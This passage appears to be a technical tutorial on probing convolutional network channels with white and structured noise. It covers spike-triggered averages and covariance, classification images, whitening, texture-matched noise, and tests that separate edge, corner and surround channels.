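At b = −2 the average is more than six times fainter than at b = 0, but it takes only 2.3 times as many patches to estimate, because a unit that is mostly silent also contributes less random error. At more negative biases, the number of patches needed rises steeply. Each patch that activates the unit is more informative, since it must contain a marked edge, but almost all patches fail to activate it and are wasted.

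This is less of a problem in a convolutional layer, because the filter is the same at every position. One 28 by 28 image supplies 676 patches, so about 2,400 images would be enough even at b = −6. But a unit deep in the network whose receptive field covers the whole image gets only one patch per image.

Such a unit's filter also has more pixels to estimate. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006), in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, show that when the error is small, the angle between the estimated and true filters grows with the square root of the ratio of pixels to spikes. By this rule, a filter covering all 784 pixels of an MNIST image needs about 87 times as much data as a 3 by 3 filter for the same accuracy, if the two respond equally strongly. Averaging only the pixels inside a unit's receptive field therefore reduces the amount of data needed.

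### Units whose average is blank

Some units have an average of zero however many images we use. Suppose a unit computes (w·x)². A patch x and its negative −x are equally likely and produce the same output, so they cancel:

mean of (w·x)² · x = 0

The same happens to the absolute-difference channel, which adds the two paired edge filters, so edges with ink on the right cancel edges with ink on the left in the average. A blank average can therefore mean that a unit responds to nothing in the noise, that the experimenter used too few images, or that the unit responds equally to a pattern and its negative. The mean output distinguishes the first case from the third, since the absolute-difference channel is active on nearly every patch.

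The usual remedy is to look at the spread of the images as well as their mean. Spike-triggered covariance, in its general form for units with graded outputs, is the matrix

C = Σ aₙ (xₙ − m)(xₙ − m)ᵀ / Σ aₙ

where m is the response-weighted average divided by the mean output. The matrix C describes how widely the images vary in each direction once we have weighted them by the response. In raw white noise the variance is s² in every direction. If the weighted variance in some direction differs from s², the unit's output depends on that direction. The eigenvectors of C are the directions to check, and their eigenvalues are the variances.

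For the unit that computes (w·x)², the variance is 3s² along w and s² in every direction perpendicular to w. For the absolute-difference channel, it is 2s² along the edge pattern [-1, 0, 1] and s² in every perpendicular direction. In both cases one eigenvalue is larger than the rest, and its eigenvector is the missing filter. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, which suits a channel that responds to edges of both signs.

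Schwartz and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex that responds to a bar or edge of one orientation whether it is light or dark. Their model squares the outputs of two filters and adds the results. The simulated cell produced 4,298 spikes in response to 50,000 random stimuli of 48 values each. The spike-triggered average had no structure, but two eigenvalues were well above the other 46. The two corresponding eigenvectors may be mixtures of the original filters, because the method finds only the plane in which both filters lie.

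A variance below s² indicates a pattern that suppresses the response. In another simulation by Schwartz and colleagues, the activity of two additional filters divided the response of the main one, and two eigenvalues were clearly too low. A network channel with negative weights on some of its inputs could produce a similar result.

With limited data, the eigenvalues scatter even if the response does not depend on the stimulus. To estimate how much scatter to expect, Schwartz and colleagues shift the spikes in time relative to the stimuli, which breaks the link between them, and repeat the analysis 1,000 times. They treat eigenvalues outside the range of 95% of these runs as significant. For a network, we could shuffle the outputs among the noise images instead.

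Using the covariance requires Gaussian noise, while using the average only requires noise that is symmetric in all directions. The covariance matrix also has many more distinct entries than the average, with 45 for a 3 by 3 patch and 307,720 for a whole MNIST image.

### White noise and a digit classifier

Borji and Lin applied both traditions to trained networks. They first computed classification images for their MNIST network by generating one million white-noise images of 28 by 28 pixels, recording which digit the network assigned to each, and averaging the images assigned to each digit. This method requires only the network's answers, not its weights or channel outputs.

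The averages for the digits 0 to 7 are easy to recognise. They begin to look like digits at about 10,000 noise images. When Borji and Lin fed the averages back to the network, it classified each one as the intended digit except the average for 8, which it classified as a 2.

The network had classified most of the noise as 8, which Borji and Lin suggest is because 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. A class that receives most of the noise must have a faint average. If we subtract the mean of the noise from each of the ten averages and weight the results by each class's share of the images, they add up to roughly zero. If one class received 90% of the images, its average would therefore be the combined average of the other classes with the sign reversed and one-ninth as strong. The same arithmetic made the averages from Ahumada's correct trials faint, and it may explain why the average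 for 8 failed.

To measure how much information the averages contain, Borji and Lin used them as templates in the same way as the class averages.

| Template | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average noise, convolutional network | 25.8% | 23.71% |
| Average noise, logistic regression | 47.6% | – |
| Average training image | 63.1% | 28.69% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% |

Whether people can recognise an average is evidently a poor guide to the information in it. The noise averages for MNIST look like digits but classify much less accurately than the averages of the training images, while those for CIFAR-10 do almost as well as the training averages even though they are unrecognisable. On MNIST, the averages from logistic regression don't resemble digits, yet they classify nearly twice as many test digits correctly as those from the convolutional network.

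Borji and Lin take the recognisable averages as a hint that convolutional networks extract features the way human vision does, but the architecture alone may explain them. Logistic regression has a separate weight for every pixel, so neighbouring pixels can have opposite effects on the output. In a convolutional network with pooling, a small shift in the ink changes the output less, which favours smooth templates. Like logistic regression, a fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, and it also gave unrecognisable averages.

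The noise averages had a weaker effect on the network than real class averages. When Borji and Lin mixed a noise average equally with fresh white noise, the network gave the intended answer 20.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for a class average. When they mixed the noise average into real digits at 80% strength, the network switched to the intended answer in 21% of cases.

They also followed the psychophysical design more closely by using networks that distinguished only two digits, such as 1 and 7. Each of about 10 million trials combined a digit with noise, and they calculated the classification image from the four averages. The template became fainter as they reduced the digit's share of the input, but it kept its general shape even with pure noise.

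All of these templates describe the network's final output. For a trained network, nobody knows the correct template in advance, so Borji and Lin trained networks to have a known flaw. In one MNIST training set, they drew a small x in the top left corner of half of the zeros and relabelled those images as 1. In another, they drew a c-shaped mark in the top right corner of half of the eights and relabelled those images as 9. For CIFAR-10, they put an H-shaped mark on half of the birds and labelled those images as cats. The MNIST networks classified clean test digits almost perfectly but misclassified every zero or eight that carried the mark.

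In all three cases, the classification images showed a strong new feature where the mark was. The average gradient of the network's error with respect to each pixel, which requires access to the weights, showed it less clearly. The test is a useful control because the experimenters knew what the network had learned. However, they also knew where to look, and they did not have someone else search a mixture of clean and tampered networks, so the test does not measure how often the method would miss a mark or find one that was not there. The MNIST tests were also favourable to the method, because the corners of digit images are nearly always blank and little else competes with the mark there.

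### From the first layer to deeper ones

Borji and Lin then studied individual units by feeding one million random patterns to each network and using the responses to derive filters for two convolutional layers of the MNIST network and four layers of a CIFAR-10 network. They report that the first-layer patterns recovered from noise are exactly the same as the trained weights. They compared the two visually, without a numerical measure of similarity.

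The derivation predicts this agreement. With Gaussian white noise, the average for a first-layer unit must have the shape of its weights, apart from random error, even in a network with random weights. The result therefore confirms that the procedure works, but it provides no new information about the network, because the first-layer weights can be read directly.

The derivation does not extend to deeper layers, because it requires the output to depend on a single sum of products. Consider a second-layer channel that adds two first-layer outputs after their ReLUs: one from the edge filter [-1, 0, 1] and one from the same filter turned on its side, which responds to ink below and paper above. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so with s = 1 we get half of

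| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average correctly describes which pixels raise the output on noise, but it poorly predicts how the channel responds to an actual edge. It looks like a detector for diagonal edges with ink to the lower right, and such an edge drives the channel to 2. An edge with ink to the upper right still drives the channel to 1, because the vertical-edge filter responds and the ReLU removes the other filter's negative output. The diagonal template gives 0 for that edge. Schwartz and colleagues describe the same problem in neurons. If several filters feed a neuron, its spike-triggered average is a blend of them and may match none. Chichilnisky likewise expected his model to suit the retina best and to become less reliable further along the visual pathway, although it does describe some cells in the cortex.

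Borji and Lin show patterns for deeper layers, some with oriented structure, but units in those layers have no single array of pixel weights to compare the patterns with. Borji and Lin left covariance analysis, which could separate some of the blended filters, to future work.

Some filters in the CIFAR-10 network were dead with ReLUs, so before analysing it they also had to replace the ReLU in the convolutional layers with tanh, an S-shaped function that outputs values between −1 and 1. This helps because the general form of the factor in the derivation is s² times the mean slope of the output function. The slope of a ReLU is 0 whenever the unit is inactive, so a unit that never responds has an average of zero. The slope of tanh is positive everywhere, so every first-layer filter shows up in its unit's average. In deeper layers, though, the units receive different inputs from those in the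 ReLU network, so their averages describe only the tanh network. A ReLU filter that doesn't respond to noise may also still respond to photographs, and its lack of response to noise would then be worth knowing about.

White noise is especially likely to fail to activate deeper units, because it contains so little of any large pattern. For example, a template that covers 100 pixels of ink with weights of 0.1 each has a length of 1. An image with ink in exactly those pixels gives a sum of products of 10. White noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives sums with a standard deviation of 1, however many pixels a template of length 1 covers. If the unit needs a sum of at least 5 to respond, the matching image activates it, but fewer than one in three million noise images do.

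Another way to find an input that such a unit responds to is to optimise an image instead of relying on random samples. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) applied this method to the human brain. The study used the activations of InceptionV3 to predict fMRI responses, which track blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue, and then adjusted images to raise the predicted response of a chosen cube or region. The targeted regions responded reliably when people viewed the images in a scanner. Optimisation usually follows the gradient of the response, so it requires access to the network's internals, or a model that stands in for the brain, whereas white noise requires only a record of inputs and outputs. Optimisation also returns one image at a time. For the absolute-difference channel, it would find an edge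 with ink on the left or one with ink on the right, depending on where it started, so a single run would not show that the channel responds to both.

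## Noise with built-in structure

White noise drives a unit more weakly as the unit's preferred pattern gets larger. To compare filters of different sizes fairly, we can double a filter's width by replacing each weight with a 2 by 2 block of weights, each a quarter of the original. The larger filter gives the same output on an enlarged copy of a picture, but the standard deviation of its output on white noise halves. A pattern eight times as wide as a first-layer filter therefore produces outputs an eighth as large on white noise.

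This happens because neighbouring pixels in white noise cancel each other out, and the problem largely disappears if neighbours tend to agree. Take the 100-pixel template with a threshold of 5, which almost no white-noise image activates. Suppose its weights form a 10 by 10 block, and the correlation between two pixels is 0.9 to the power of their distance, counted in horizontal plus vertical steps. The sums then have a standard deviation of 7.3 instead of 1, and about a quarter of the images activate the unit. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek write in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* that white noise also works less well than naturalistic stimuli in V2, V4 and IT, later stages of the brain's visual pathway.

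### How to make each kind of noise

Any image is a sum of stripe patterns with different spacings, orientations and offsets. The power spectrum records the strength of the stripes at each spacing and orientation, but not their offsets, which determine whether the stripes line up to form a contour. Several of the noise families below have a prescribed spectrum and random offsets.

| Family | How to generate it | What it holds fixed |
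|---|---|---|
| 1/f noise | Split white noise into stripes, divide the contrast of each by its frequency, and add them up again | The balance of coarse and fine detail |
| Band-limited or oriented noise | Keep only stripes within a range of spacings or orientations | Scale or orientation |
| Perlin noise | Blend random slopes attached to the points of a grid | The typical size of light and dark patches |
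| Dead leaves | Drop opaque shapes at random until they cover the image | Sharp contours, and junctions where shapes overlap |
| Texture-matched noise | Adjust random pixels until chosen statistics equal those of a texture | The chosen statistics |
| Class-matched noise | Draw random images with the mean and covariance of a class | Each pixel's average, and how each pair of pixels varies together |

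In photographs, contrast is roughly inversely proportional to spatial frequency, so 1/f noise has about the same balance of coarse and fine detail as a photograph. Power is the square of contrast, so it falls as 1/f². Doubling the width of an edge filter leaves the size of its outputs on 1/f noise about the same, which makes this noise a fairer probe than white noise for comparing channels at different depths.

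In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) use two kinds of noise from computer graphics to fool image classifiers. One of these, Gabor noise, is the sum of copies of one Gabor pattern placed at random points in the image. The pattern's spacing, orientation and width directly control the spectrum, which makes Gabor noise convenient for producing band-limited or oriented noise.

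Perlin noise places a random arrow of length 1 at every point of a square grid. Each arrow defines a ramp whose value is zero at its grid point and rises in the arrow's direction. The value at a pixel is a smooth blend of the ramps from the four surrounding grid points, and adding copies on finer grids gives finer detail. The result is always zero at the points of the coarsest grid, so the experimenter should shift the grid randomly between images. Otherwise, some units would always receive the same value at the centre of their receptive fields. Co and colleagues also pass the noise through a sine function, which turns gentle slopes into bands with many edges.

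*Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (Baradad, Wulff and colleagues, 2021) uses dead leaves images made of circles, triangles and rectangles whose sizes follow an exponential distribution. The images have a spectrum like that of photographs. Unlike in Gaussian noise, neighbouring pixels are usually identical because they lie on the same shape, but occasionally differ greatly where a border separates them.

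Baradad and colleagues made this noise to train networks, not to probe them. They trained a network without labels on 1.3 million noise images, then fitted a linear classifier to its features using photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The classifier reached 38.3% accuracy when the network had been trained on dead leaves images, and 56.0% when it had been trained on noise that copied the typical spectrum, colours and local contrasts of photographs. Accuracy was 10.8% with an untrained network and 86.1% with one trained on ImageNet. Images without objects can therefore teach a network features that are useful for photographs, which makes it plausible that such images also activate many of the channels that a network learns from photographs.

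### What the spectrum of the noise reveals

A linear filter changes the contrast of each stripe pattern but not its spacing or orientation. Let S(f) be the power of the noise at frequency f, and let W(f) be the filter's frequency response, the factor by which it multiplies the contrast of those stripes. The contributions of different stripes add up, so the variance of the output before the ReLU is

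Var(z) = Σ S(f) · |W(f)|²

If the noise is Gaussian, so is the output, and its mean and this variance describe it completely. The output's mean depends only on the bias, the sum of the weights and the mean brightness of the noise.

We can use narrow-band noise to measure |W(f)|² one frequency at a time. For the edge filter [-1, 0, 1] and vertical stripes λ pixels apart, |W(f)|² equals 4 sin²(2π/λ). Noise with a variance of 1 therefore gives an output variance of 0.59 when the stripes are 16 pixels apart, 2 when they are 8 apart and 4 when they are 4 apart. When they are 2 apart, the output is zero because the filter subtracts pixels that are always equal. Horizontal stripes also give zero for the same reason. We can learn the filter's preferred scale and orientation from these variances alone.

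With broader noise, the ranking of channels depends heavily on the spectrum. The table gives the standard deviation of each hand-made channel's output before the ReLU, for white noise and for the smooth noise with neighbour correlation 0.9 described above. Both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 1.

| Channel | White noise | Smooth noise |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 1.41 | 0.62 |
| Corner | 2.00 | 0.38 |
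| Background | 0.33 | 0.91 |

The corner channel appears most responsive under white noise and least responsive under smooth noise, so a report that a channel "responds strongly to noise" is incomplete without the noise's spectrum.

Gaussian noise also cannot distinguish two filters with the same |W(f)|², such as [−1, 0, 1] and [1, 0, −1], because the formula contains only the size of W(f) and so gives both the same distribution of outputs. An edge filter and a line filter, which responds to a thin stroke, can also be practically indistinguishable under Gaussian noise. In the Gabor formula, an offset φ of π/2 gives an edge filter and an offset of 0 gives a line filter. For stripes 8 pixels apart and a patch size σ of 4 pixels, their squared frequency responses never differ by more than about 0.02% of the peak. We can tell them apart on a drawn edge, because the edge filter responds most strongly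 at the border and the line filter responds most strongly two pixels to one side.

This limit applies to the strength of the response. A response-weighted average retains the offsets, so it distinguishes a first-layer edge filter from a line filter, unless the channel's average is blank.

Smooth noise also makes the outputs of different filters more alike, because the same few broad stripes dominate them all. Sharpee and colleagues estimate that if power falls with frequency as 1/f², the squared correlation between the outputs of a random filter and a fixed one averages 4π/ln²D for images of D pixels. For a 30 by 30 patch this is 0.27, compared with about 0.001 for white noise. Smooth noise therefore activates a channel more easily, but working out which filter produced the responses takes more care.

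### The same spectrum with and without contours

We can test for sensitivity to contours by comparing dead leaves with Gaussian noise that has the same spectrum. We can make the Gaussian images by giving white noise the average spectrum of many dead-leaves images. If the leaves have Gaussian grey levels, individual pixels also have the same distribution in both sets. The sets differ in whether their component stripes line up to form contours, corners and the junctions where one leaf covers the border of another. A preference for a certain scale or orientation cannot explain a difference in response, since each scale and orientation is equally strong in both sets.

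Suppose a single row of pixels has a border between any two neighbours with probability 0.1, and each new leaf gets a random grey level with a standard deviation of 1. Two pixels at distance d lie on the same leaf with probability 0.9^d, so their correlation is also 0.9^d. The table compares the edge channel's outputs on this row and on a Gaussian row with the same correlations.

| | Gaussian row | Row of leaves |
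|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation before the ReLU | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Mean output with no bias | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Share of positions active with a bias of −2 | 0.06% | 1.5% |

With no bias, the edge channel responds less on average to the leaves than to the Gaussian noise, even though only the leaves have sharp edges, because it outputs zero at the 81% of positions where no border falls between its two outer pixels. With a bias of −2, the channel responds only to large steps and is active about 25 times as often on the leaves as on the noise. The mean response can therefore be misleading, and it is safer to compare the strongest responses and check whether they occur at borders, whose positions are known because the program drew them. Even an ordinary linear filter with a ReLU produces a difference in response, so a difference does not establish that a channel recognises shapes.

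Researchers have made a similar comparison with textures. To study what changes between the first two stages of processing, Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, used 225 synthetic textures from 15 families and 225 noise images with the same spectra. They made the noise by randomising the offsets of the stripes in the textures. Their network was a variant of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. For each unit they computed a modulation index

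M = (response to texture − response to noise) / (response to texture + response to noise)

The average index was −0.04 in the first layer and 0.18 in the second. An index of 0.18 means the response to texture was 44% stronger than the response to noise. In earlier recordings from macaques, the index was about 0 in the primary visual cortex (V1) and 0.12 in the next area, V2.

The second layer's preference depended on training. Its index fell to 0.05 with random weights in the second layer only, and was 0.01 with random weights in both layers. The network did not match V2 in detail, because different textures produced the largest index in each. The test shows that second-layer units respond to something beyond the spectrum, but it doesn't identify the feature, because textures differ from random-offset noise in many ways.

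A texture model could narrow this down by holding more properties fixed. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (Zhao and Simoncelli, 2026) defines a texture as the most random set of images in which certain statistics fₖ have given averages. The probability of an image x is proportional to exp(−Σ λₖ fₖ(x)), where the numbers λₖ are chosen to produce those averages. One way to make a new image is to start from random pixels and adjust them until their statistics match those of a reference texture.

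Earlier models used statistics chosen by hand or taken from a network trained to recognise objects. Taking them from a network is partly circular when the aim is to probe a similar network, because the noise is then matched to the texture using features like the ones being probed. Zhao and Simoncelli learned 512 statistics by training a model to remove noise from a million texture patches. The resulting textures look as good as or better than those of a leading earlier model with about 177,000 statistics taken from a recognition network. The model can also produce a gradual series from one texture to another, with uniform textures in between, which an experimenter could use to find the point at which a channel starts to respond. But the learned statistics have no names, so if a channel responds to these images and not to random-offset noise, the experimenter still has to work out what property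 captured by the 512 numbers it depends on.

### When the noise leaves its own pattern in the average

Correlated pixels distort the response-weighted average. If a pixel affects a unit's output, its neighbours will appear to affect it too, simply because they tend to have similar values. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix C, the derivation for white noise gives the more general result

A = P(unit is active) · C · w

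The average is thus the filter blurred by the correlations of the noise. For the edge filter [-1, 0, 1] in noise whose correlation is 0.9 to the power of the distance, C · w has these values to the right of the centre, with the same values in negative on the left:

| Distance from the centre | True weight | Value in C · w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.15 |

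A filter that compares two neighbouring pixels now looks like a step several pixels wide, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the channel compares large areas.

The remedy, called whitening, is to multiply by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

w ∝ C⁻¹ · A

In this example, C⁻¹ takes each value times 1.81, subtracts 0.9 times the sum of its two neighbours, and divides by 0.19. This gives (1.81 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.171) / 0.19 = 1 at distance 1 and 0 at distances 2 and 3, which recovers the true filter. Borji and Lin point out that the whitened average is the same as a linear regression of the response on the pixels. However, whitening can also amplify random error. Here it multiplies stripes 2 pixels apart by 19, along with any error that resembles them, because the noise contained so little fine detail.

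Whitening also relies on the noise being Gaussian. Sharpee and colleagues show that for non-Gaussian inputs, the average contains an additional term that multiplying by C⁻¹ does not remove. The term vanishes if the response is linear and grows as the inputs become less Gaussian. In their simulations, the error also grew as the unit's threshold became sharper. In the earlier example with binary pixels and weights of 1 and 2, whitening changes nothing because the pixels are uncorrelated, yet with a bias of −2 the average still makes the two weights look equal.

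Sharpee and colleagues measured this error in a simulation. They gave a model neuron with a known filter and a noisy threshold a series of 30 by 30 patches from black-and-white photographs. After whitening, the overlap between the recovered filter and the true one was only 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. More data would not have helped, because they calculated the average from the neuron's exact response probabilities. Whitening did recover the filter when they used Gaussian noise with the same covariance, so the correlations alone did not cause the error.

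They propose a method that works for any distribution of inputs. It tries a candidate filter v, computes its sum of products x with every input, and compares how often each value of x occurs overall and when the neuron responds. The score is the information that a response carries about x:

I(v) = Σ P(x | response) · log₂[P(x | response) / P(x)]

An optimiser adjusts v to maximise this score. With about 50,000 spikes, the overlap between v and the true filter rose to 0.92. For a model cell with two filters, the optimiser adjusted two candidates together, and the plane containing them had an overlap of 0.82 with the plane containing the true filters. With natural images, even a random filter was likely to account for 60% of the information in this cell's responses. A proposed filter can therefore predict responses quite well and still have the wrong shape if the inputs are strongly correlated.

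Borji and Lin also ran experiments that replaced white noise with noise built from Gabor patterns. They described each MNIST training image as a weighted sum of 960 Gabor patterns with three scales, four orientations and two offsets, then found the 250 combinations of weights that vary most across the training set. To make each noise image, they gave each combination a random value within its observed range and added up the weighted patterns. For CIFAR-10 they used 1,520 patterns and 600 combinations per colour. They repeated the template test with one million of these noise images.

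| Data set | White noise | Gabor-based noise | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.8% | 35.5% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | – | 41.21% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.71% | 21.67% | 10% |

The MNIST averages also looked more like digits than before. However, this noise varies most along the same patterns as the training digits, so its averages will tend to look like digits even if the network's own templates do not. Borji and Lin do not describe whitening these averages. Repeating the experiment with an untrained network could show how much of the gain came from the noise. The same concern applies more strongly to their experiment in which a briefly trained image generator supplied the noise and about 100 images were enough for recognisable averages. On CIFAR-10, the added structure lowered the accuracy slightly.

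Structured noise also left some classes with very few images. On Fashion-MNIST, the network assigned 484,047 of the million images to one class and only 3 to another. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the averages from the best of seven networks classified 0.18% of the photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. That network assigned no noise images to 564 of the classes, and GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) left 999 empty. These networks had been trained on 224 by 224 pixel images but were given 32 by 32 pixel noise to save computing time, so the test was unfavourable to them.

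### Noise matched to a class

Class-matched noise retains some of the information that a class average loses. In the split class, for example, the edge channel outputs 0 between the two grey bars of the average image. The covariance reflects that when one bar is present, the other is absent. A Gaussian image with the same mean and covariance therefore has a left bar of strength 0.5 + 0.5g and a right bar of strength 0.5 − 0.5g, where g is a random number with a standard deviation of 1. On these Gaussian images, the edge channel's mean response between the bars is 0.40, close to the 0.50 it gives on real images.

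The match is imperfect because most of these images contain two bars of unequal strength, which no real image in the class does. In 32% of them, some pixels also fall outside the range 0 to 1. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) address the second problem with an optimiser that keeps pixels within that range while making the images as random as the mean and covariance permit. They also make simpler noise by drawing each pixel independently from the values it takes in the class, which removes all correlations between pixels.

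Belrose and colleagues used these images to find out which statistics networks rely on at each stage of training. Earlier work had trained networks on synthetic images and tested them on real ones. They instead trained networks on real images and tested them on synthetic ones at many points during training. They reasoned that a network which relies only on means and covariances should classify images that have the right mean and covariance but are otherwise random. It should also change its answer if we give images of one class the mean and covariance of another.

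For the second test they altered real images with the formula

T(x) = A(x − m₁) + m₂

where m₁ and m₂ are the means of the original and the target class. The matrix A changes the covariance to that of the target class while moving the pixels as little as possible. For a single pixel, A is just the ratio of the two standard deviations. An edited aeroplane keeps much of its own detail, so a network that relies on such detail should still call it an aeroplane.

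Early in training on CIFAR-10, the networks met both conditions to a considerable extent. After about 1,000 of 65,000 training steps, one type of convolutional network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the target class, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy on independent-pixel noise peaked first, and accuracy on noise with the right covariance peaked later and higher. With further training, the networks became less sensitive to both statistics, and their accuracy on these tests often fell below 10%. Network size made little difference.

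On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the decline was small. Belrose and colleagues suggest that this is because means and covariances are enough to produce realistic images for these datasets. Their synthetic MNIST digits are easy to recognise, but their synthetic CIFAR-10 images look nothing like the intended objects. Class-matched noise is therefore a reasonable probe for a fully trained digit network. If a network fully trained on photographs responds weakly to it, that may only mean that the network now relies on more complex features.

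These experiments measured only the network's final output, but the same images can also test individual channels. If a channel's feature maps have similar distributions on real images of a class and on matched noise, the mean and covariance are enough to explain how strongly it responds to that class. If the channel responds only to the real images, its response depends on structure that the covariance does not capture, such as a sharp contour or a junction.

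## Telling edge, corner and surround channels apart

One response is rarely enough to identify what a channel detects, because different kinds of channel often respond to the same probe in the same way. For example, a channel that doesn't respond to a blank image but responds along the outline of the average 3 may detect edges, thin lines or gradual shading. To decide among these, we write down how each kind of channel would respond to several probes, then run a probe for which the expected responses differ.

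The table lists predictions for the edge, corner and surround channels, each beside a rival explanation that would produce the same response. The edge channel here responds to vertical edges with ink on the right, and the surround channel responds only when an object is present.

| Role | Probe | Predicted response | Rival with the same response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Blank page | None | Corner channel |
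| Edge | Class average | Blurred line along the left sides of strokes | Detector for gradual shading |
| Edge | White noise | An average with ink on the right and paper on the left | Blend of filters with similar orientations |
| Edge | Oriented noise | Strongest for vertical stripes | Thin-line channel |
| Edge | Drawn shapes | Left side of a vertical bar, wherever it is | Object-boundary detector |
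| Corner | Blank page | None | Edge channel |
| Corner | Class average | Faint spots or nothing | Edge channel with a high threshold |
| Corner | White noise | An average like a diagonal edge, if the channel combines two edges | Diagonal-edge channel |
| Corner | Oriented noise | Weak for stripes of any single orientation | Detector for checked patterns |
| Corner | Drawn shapes | A corner of a square, but not its sides | Diagonal-edge channel with a threshold |
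| Surround | Blank page | None | Edge channel |
| Surround | Class average | Clear band around the digit | Channel for blank paper |
| Surround | White noise | Weak, since there is no object | Any unit tuned to a large pattern |
| Surround | Oriented noise | The same for every orientation | Centre-surround filter |
| Surround | Drawn shapes | The area outside each shape | Outline channel with a wide halo |

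A diagonal-edge channel, for example, responds like the corner channel to white noise and to a drawn square. Diagonal stripes separate them because they drive the diagonal-edge channel strongly and the corner channel weakly. These predictions only concern what a channel responds to, so we have to switch the channel off to find out what the network uses it for.

### Orientation, contrast sign and phase

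The standard probe for an edge channel is a grating, a pattern of regular stripes whose brightness follows a cosine. Rotating the grating tests the channel's orientation. Sliding it sideways tests the effect of phase, which is the position of the stripes relative to the unit. Take vertical stripes 4 pixels apart:

I(c) = 0.5 + 0.5 cos(πc/2 − φ)

At column 0, the edge filter [-1, 0, 1] outputs sin φ, and the line filter [-1, 2, -1] outputs cos φ. The table gives the outputs of four channels built from these filters.

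| Channel | φ = 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge filter, after the ReLU | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Line filter, after the ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute difference of neighbours | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Edge squared plus line squared | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The absolute-difference channel ignores contrast sign but still depends on phase, since it gives no output when a stripe is centred on the unit. The sum of squares, the usual model of a complex cell, does not depend on phase. Testing only phases of 90° and 270° would not distinguish the two channels.

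Swapping the light and dark stripes of a grating has the same effect as sliding the grating by half a cycle, so a grating cannot test contrast sign separately from phase. We need a single drawn edge and its negative to do that.

Phase-invariant units occur in trained networks, but their number depends on the architecture. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), Cadena, Weis and colleagues looked for them in two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. For each unit, they optimised a batch of images together so that every image activated the unit strongly while the two most similar images were as different as possible. Running an ordinary optimiser several times is a poor substitute. On a model complex cell with slightly uneven responses to phase, four of six random starts ended at the same image, which would make the cell look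 like a simple edge detector.

To measure phase invariance, they also optimised a texture twice as large as the unit's receptive field and fed crops of it to the unit. Some VGG-19 units responded to the crops about as strongly as to images optimised for them individually, so the position of the pattern hardly mattered. ResNet-50 had almost no such units in layers with receptive fields of similar size. Units in a VGG-19 with random weights tolerated much less variation in the image, so the invariance comes from training, not just the architecture. Like the absolute-difference channel, a perfectly phase-invariant unit has a blank response-weighted average.

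In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Le and Kayal (2020) prove that a single linear unit cannot detect edges of all colours, mainly because reversing an edge's colours reverses the sign of the filter's response, so a threshold that passes one version blocks the other. They trained one unit to separate diagonal edges in random colours from random noise, and its accuracy stayed at 50%. A small network with three filters in a hidden layer reached 99.9%.

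Le and Kayal then searched a trained VGG-16 for the units that best separated edges of a given orientation from noise. The best first-layer unit was right 56% of the time and the best second-layer unit 63%. In the third layer, the best units reached between 87% and 98%, depending on the orientation. These figures are upper limits because Le and Kayal chose each unit's threshold on the test images. If we call a first-layer channel an edge channel, we should therefore also state its colours and contrast sign.

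Some channels respond at the outlines of objects without detecting a step in brightness. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Photographs often have this combination where a sharply focused object, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head, meets a blurred background. The units could be mistaken for edge detectors in such pictures, but one of them also responded to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen.

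The researchers tested these units on drawn images with fine stripes on one side and coarse stripes on the other, varying the boundary's orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full circle. If both halves have the same mean brightness, a wide edge filter outputs roughly zero at the boundary because the stripes average out on each side. A plain step from ink to paper provides the complementary test, an edge without texture.

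White noise would probably not reveal this role. If a unit compares only the strength of fine detail on its two sides, it responds equally to an image and its negative, so the response-weighted average is blank. Outside InceptionV1, the same study found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, always about 30% of the way through the network. In InceptionV1, the next layer uses them mainly to detect object boundaries, usually regardless of which side has the fine detail.

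### Corners: both edges or either one

A second-layer unit could detect corners by combining two edge filters. Let v be the output of [-1, 0, 1] before the ReLU, which is positive where ink is on the right. Let h be the output of the same filter turned on its side, which is positive where ink is below. We can combine them in two ways:

both: ReLU(h + v − t)

either: ReLU(h) + ReLU(v)

For pixels between 0 and 1, neither h nor v can exceed 1, so with t = 1 the "both" unit responds only if a horizontal and a vertical edge occur together. The "either" unit, whose white-noise average looked like a diagonal-edge detector earlier, responds to each edge on its own.

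White noise does not separate the two units. For Gaussian noise of variance s², the earlier formula gives

A(both) = s² · P(h + v > t) · (w_h + w_v)

A(either) = s² · ½ · (w_h + w_v)

Here w_h and w_v are the weights of the two filters. With s = 1 and t = 1, the probability in the first formula is 0.31. Both averages therefore show the same diagonal pattern, with one only somewhat fainter than the other.

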